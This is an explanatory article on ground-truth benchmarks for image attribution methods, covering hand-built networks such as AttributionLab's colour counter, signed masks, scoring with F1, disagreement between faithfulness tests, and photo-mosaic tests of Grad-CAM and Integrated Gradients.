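The network first has to recognise exact colours. It does this with ReLU, a standard operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. To check whether a channel value x is greater than a whole number i, it computes

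G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)).

For example, G(6, 4) = 2 − 1 = 1 and G(4, 4) = 0. A whole number is 5 if it is greater than 4 but not greater than 5, so ReLU(G(x, 4) − G(x, 5)) equals 1 when x is 5 and 0 for any other whole number. Each colour needs three such detectors, one for each of its red, green and blue values. Their sum is 3 only for an exact match, so subtracting 2 and applying ReLU gives 1 for the target colour and 0 for any other.

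Convolutional layers then count the matches for each colour. Finally, a step called softmax turns the four counts into probabilities:

probability of a colour = e^(its count) ÷ (sum of e^(count) over the four colours).

One version of the network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, which is comparable to a small trained network.

### Masks with signs

Suppose a tiny image has 5 red pixels, 3 blue, 2 green and 1 yellow. The network outputs "red". The table shows what happens when one pixel changes to the background colour.

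| Pixel removed | Probability of red | Change | Mask value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.831 | – | – |
| Red | 0.644 | −0.187 | +1 |
| Blue | 0.895 | +0.064 | −1 |
| Green | 0.853 | +0.022 | −1 |
| Yellow | 0.839 | +0.008 | −1 |

Background pixels get 0 because the network doesn't count them. The positive mask contains the red pixels, the negative mask contains the other coloured pixels, and the overall mask contains all coloured pixels regardless of sign.

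The signs follow from the function, but *AttributionLab* also treats every relevant pixel as equally relevant, although a blue pixel here has eight times the effect of a yellow one. The negative mask also depends on whether the output is read before or after softmax. Before softmax, the score for red is 5, and the other colours have no effect on it. The benchmark uses the output before softmax for Occlusion, which covers small squares of the image and records the change in output. An accurate Occlusion map of the red count would therefore leave the other colours blank and miss the whole negative mask.

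The score is F1, computed from a soft precision and a soft recall. With a binary mask, precision equals mass accuracy computed on absolute values. Recall is the total relevance inside the mask divided by the number of mask pixels, after scaling the map so that its strongest value is 1. A method fails if its F1 is below 0.5.

This threshold is fairly arbitrary. If a map gives nine of ten relevant pixels a value of 0.1 and the tenth a value of 1, and marks nothing else, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.19 and its F1 is 0.32. It fails even though it marks only relevant pixels. A uniform map passes if the mask covers at least a third of the image.

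Signed masks can reveal errors that an ordinary mask misses. For example, an overall mask might contain 10 red pixels and 20 in other colours. A map that marks all 30 at full strength but gives half of each group the wrong sign has an F1 of 1.0 on that mask. Only 5 of its 15 positive pixels are red, so on the positive mask its precision is 0.33, its recall 0.50 and its F1 0.40. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, showed this pattern, passing on the overall mask but failing on both signed ones. Its maps for a network trained on ImageNet also mixed signs among neighbouring pixels of similar colour, but nobody knows the correct signs for that network.

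### Rankings that disagree

The benchmark's designers compared their ground truth with three faithfulness tests that need no mask. Insertion starts from a black image and restores pixels in order of relevance, while deletion blackens them in that order. Sensitivity-N blackens random sets of N pixels and correlates the change in output with the total relevance of those pixels.

The table ranks each method on the colour task. Information Bottleneck Attribution adds noise to a hidden layer to find out which information the network needs.

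| Method | F1, positive mask | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Information Bottleneck Attribution | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSHAP | 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The paper reports rank correlations with F1 of 0.02 for insertion, 0.47 for deletion and 0.65 for Sensitivity-N, but the ranks it lists give −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02. With only eight methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so neither set of figures shows that the tests agree with the ground truth.

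Blackening a pixel can change the network's output even if the pixel was irrelevant, which the designers blame on unfamiliar inputs. They gave the network extra channels that respond to any colour other than the four target colours and the background, and connected these channels at random to the counting layers. The background has a value of 20 in red, green and blue. Black looks almost the same, but it triggers the extra channels.

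Integrated Gradients ranks first on insertion and deletion but seventh on F1, and the use of black explains much of this odd result. Its baseline in this comparison was black, so it explained the difference between the image and a black one, which is the same difference that insertion and deletion use. The grey background does affect this network when compared with black, but the mask gives it 0 because the mask is defined relative to grey. With the grey baseline, Integrated Gradients passed the F1 test that it failed with black, so its seventh place is better evidence against the black baseline than against the method.

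LIME's first place also depends on the segmentation algorithm. It ran with Quickshift, and passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6. With Felzenszwalb, another common algorithm, it fails at 0.5, and with SAM, a large trained segmentation model, it passes at both thresholds. Even perfect segments would not give a perfect score on the exact mask, because half of each patch is background. A map that covers exactly the winning patch has a precision of about 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67.

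A second comparison, labelled as free of the unfamiliar-colour effect, has reported correlations of 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81, though the correlations calculated from the listed ranks are 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43. Agreement is better with either set, but this comparison used the overall mask instead of the positive one, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing the effect.

### Dividing the credit

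Knowing a network's function doesn't determine how much credit to assign each pixel. In another *AttributionLab* task, the network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder when the count is divided by 30. The mask gives every white pixel a value of 1, but removing one can lower or raise the output. With 100 white pixels, removing one lowers the output from 10 to 9, while with 90, removing one raises it from 0 to 29.

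Removing any one white pixel changes the answer in the second image too. But Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide the difference between the output for the image and the output for a black image among the pixels. Both outputs are 0, and interchangeable pixels get equal shares, so each of the 90 pixels gets 0. These shares are correct, but they don't measure the effect of removing a single pixel. Only about one image in 30 should have this problem, and Integrated Gradients reached the best possible precision and recall on nearly all images in this task.

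Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, hand-built a network that detects small patterns and combines them with logical rules, and they had to choose an explicit rule for dividing credit between the patterns. Their ground truth traces influence backwards from the class score. If a rule needs two patterns, each gets the full influence, and if either would do and both are present, each gets half. This differs from both measures compared for FunnyBirds, single removal and Shapley values. They excluded images in which the class required the absence of a pattern that was itself defined with an "or", because the ground truth for those images was ambiguous.

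For patterns that support the class, each pixel's relevance is the influence multiplied by the detector's weight for that pixel and the pixel's value. If the influence is 1, pixels with values ½, 1 and ½ and weights 1, 0 and −1 get ½, 0 and −½. This closely resembles the formula for Input×Gradient, so methods of that kind have an advantage.

Their masks are also signed, meaning they distinguish pixels that support the class from pixels that count against it. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad both had a precision of 0.70 on the supporting pixels, but only 0.44 and 0.47, respectively, on the pixels that counted against the class.

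### An exact value for every pixel

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, design the labelling function and leave the network to learn it. One of their datasets has images with up to two circles, two squares and two crosses, in random sizes and places. In the simplest version, the label is a weighted sum,

label = 0.55 × a + 0.27 × b + 0.18 × c,

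where a, b and c are the counts of the three shapes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight of a shape becomes the importance of its pixels. The researchers argue that a network which predicts the label well must have learned these weights.

A shape's weight does not determine the exact value of each of its pixels. The label depends on the number of circles, not their size. If every circle pixel gets 0.55, a circle of 400 pixels has four times as much total importance as one of 100, although both add the same amount to the label.

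Another version of the label passes each scaled count through a sine curve, so that 0, 1 and 2 circles contribute 0, 0.39 and 0.55. Removing a circle then lowers the label by 0.39 if it is the only one and by 0.16 if there are two, so the fixed weight of 0.55 does not match the effect in either case.

In the classification version, the label is 1 if the weighted count of one shape minus half the weighted count of another is at least 0. An image with one circle and no squares is labeled 1, but so is an empty image, where the difference is 0. Removing anything from the first image therefore leaves the label at 1, even though the circle is marked as important in the ground truth.

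### Checking the ground truth with LIME

To verify their ground truth, the researchers compared it with LIME's explanations. They changed LIME to try every combination of visible and hidden objects, at most 2⁶ = 64. They measured agreement by the earth mover's distance, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

They ran three experiments. As LIME tried more combinations, its maps moved closer to the ground truth, which they took as confirmation that LIME was faithful. They then applied LIME with more combinations to the labelling function itself. For the weighted sum on the shapes dataset, its distance from the ground truth was 0.05, compared with 0.87 for LIME with the fewest combinations. For a trained network, the distance was 0.07. They concluded that the ground truth was correct.

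The argument as presented is circular, because the evidence for LIME's faithfulness is that it approaches the ground truth, and the evidence for the ground truth is that it agrees with LIME. A wrong ground truth that shared LIME's assumptions would pass all three experiments but would be an unfair basis for comparing LIME with other methods.

Some of the evidence is still valid despite this objection. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's responses, so if the model is itself a weighted sum and LIME is given all the combinations, it must recover the weights almost exactly. No experiment is needed to show this. The result for the trained network is informative because it suggests that hiding a shape changes the network's output roughly as the labelling function predicts. But hiding the shapes and recording the output would show this directly, without LIME. And since LIME gives all the pixels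 of a hidden object the same value, it can't confirm the importance of individual pixels.

In a 2026 study of bird silhouettes, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticize the 2023 method for using global importance, which is the same for every image, instead of local importance. They instead remove parts, which works even if the network is inaccurate because it measures whatever the network learned. Their bird classifier had an F1 of 0.89, and a classifier for the birds' outlines, converted into sequences of numbers, had an F1 of 0.63.

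### Built and trained networks

Measuring a trained network also avoids the main objection to hand-built ones, that they may be too unlike the networks people use. The colour counter is an extreme case, because it stops counting a pixel as red if one channel is off by a single step out of 255. Trained networks rarely depend on such exact values. *AttributionLab* therefore presents its benchmark as a sanity check. A method that fails it does not work on all networks of this type, but passing proves little. The benchmark covers convolutional and fully connected networks but not transformers.

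Lee and colleagues compared hand-built and trained networks using tables of numbers instead of images. In most of their tests, explanations had larger errors on the trained networks, as expected if those networks had learned the function imperfectly. The result was reversed in one test, which used features that cancel the effect of others, much as a recent fever drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In that test, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on the trained one.

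Lee and colleagues think this happens because their hand-built network cancels each feature in a single unit. That unit's output and gradient both become 0, so neither feature gets any relevance. A trained network probably spreads the cancellation over many units, some of which still pass a gradient. A method can therefore fail on a hand-built network because of how someone wired it, even though another network computes nearly the same function.

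Hand-built networks make programming errors easier to find. In another of these tests, some features had no effect on the predicted class, so DeepLIFT should have ignored them. The version in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that the software applied to the wrong output. Correcting that step reduced the error to 0. On a trained network, it would have been much harder to tell whether the problem came from the software or the network.

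### Mosaics of photographs

Another approach keeps the trained weights and controls which pixels can affect the output. It builds on a test that Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021. The tester combines photographs of different classes into a grid, computes a heat map for one of the classes, and measures the share of positive relevance in that class's cell. This share is mass accuracy with the whole cell as the mask, so a uniform map scores 0.25 on a 2×2 grid.

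These tests need no hand-drawn masks, and they treat an object's surroundings as relevant along with the object. If a network recognises a train partly by its tracks, an explanation map is not penalised for marking the tracks.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) built mosaics from ImageNet photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. An ordinary network can still use evidence from the wrong cell. In one mosaic containing two dogs of different breeds, the score for one breed also depends on features of the other dog, because the breeds look alike and the network pools evidence from the whole mosaic. A faithful heat map should therefore mark both dogs, but the test counts marking the other dog as an error.

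Rao and colleagues therefore built a disconnected version. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers alone, and a separate copy of the final classifier handles its features. The score for a class then depends on only one cell, so any relevance assigned to the other cells is provably wrong. To make the test harder, they put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right cells. DFKI lists both kinds of mosaic under synthetic datasets, but only the disconnected kind guarantees that the other cells cannot affect the score.

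When plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were applied to the input pixels of ordinary mosaics, positive relevance was almost as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. Both methods were nearly perfect on disconnected mosaics, but this test is easy for them because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero. The result would be the same for a network with random weights.

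Grad-CAM did worse on the disconnected mosaics than on the ordinary ones because it marked both photographs of the repeated class. Suppose one of the network's channels responds with strength 4 to both photographs, and its gradient is 1 in the top left cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to ¼ and applies this weight everywhere, so both photographs get ¼ × 4 = 1 and the score is 0.5. Layer-CAM, a variant that weights each location by its own gradient, gives the top left photograph 4 and the other 0.

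Grad-CAM does make an error here, but the disconnection helps to cause it. An ordinary ResNet18, one of the two networks in the study, ends by averaging each channel over all locations. This makes each channel's gradient the same everywhere, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. The result is evidence that Grad-CAM can fail on networks that treat locations differently, but much weaker evidence that it fails on an ordinary ResNet18.

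### Inside the cell

Grad-CAM has a good reputation partly because it explains only the network's last layers, where coarse features already separate the objects. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the same layer as Grad-CAM, the two methods had comparable scores on ordinary mosaics.

Blurring the map could also raise its score at the input. With the widest blur tested on the network VGG11, Integrated Gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM. To see how this can happen, suppose the pixels in the correct cell alternate between 3 and −1, and those in the other three cells between 2 and −2. The score counts only positive values, so it is 3 ÷ (3 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 0.33. Averaging neighbouring pixels gives 1 in the correct cell and 0 elsewhere, which raises the score to 1.0.

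Blurring to remove noise that cancels out is reasonable, but this blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels in cells 224 pixels across, so it erased most of the detail within a photograph. The score doesn't measure that loss. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use their method to judge relevance within the correct cell, because the ground truth there is unknown. If the network recognises a dog by its face, a map that marks only a patch of grass in the same photograph still scores 1.0. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, the 2023 follow-up, uses the same kinds of mosaic and has the same limit.
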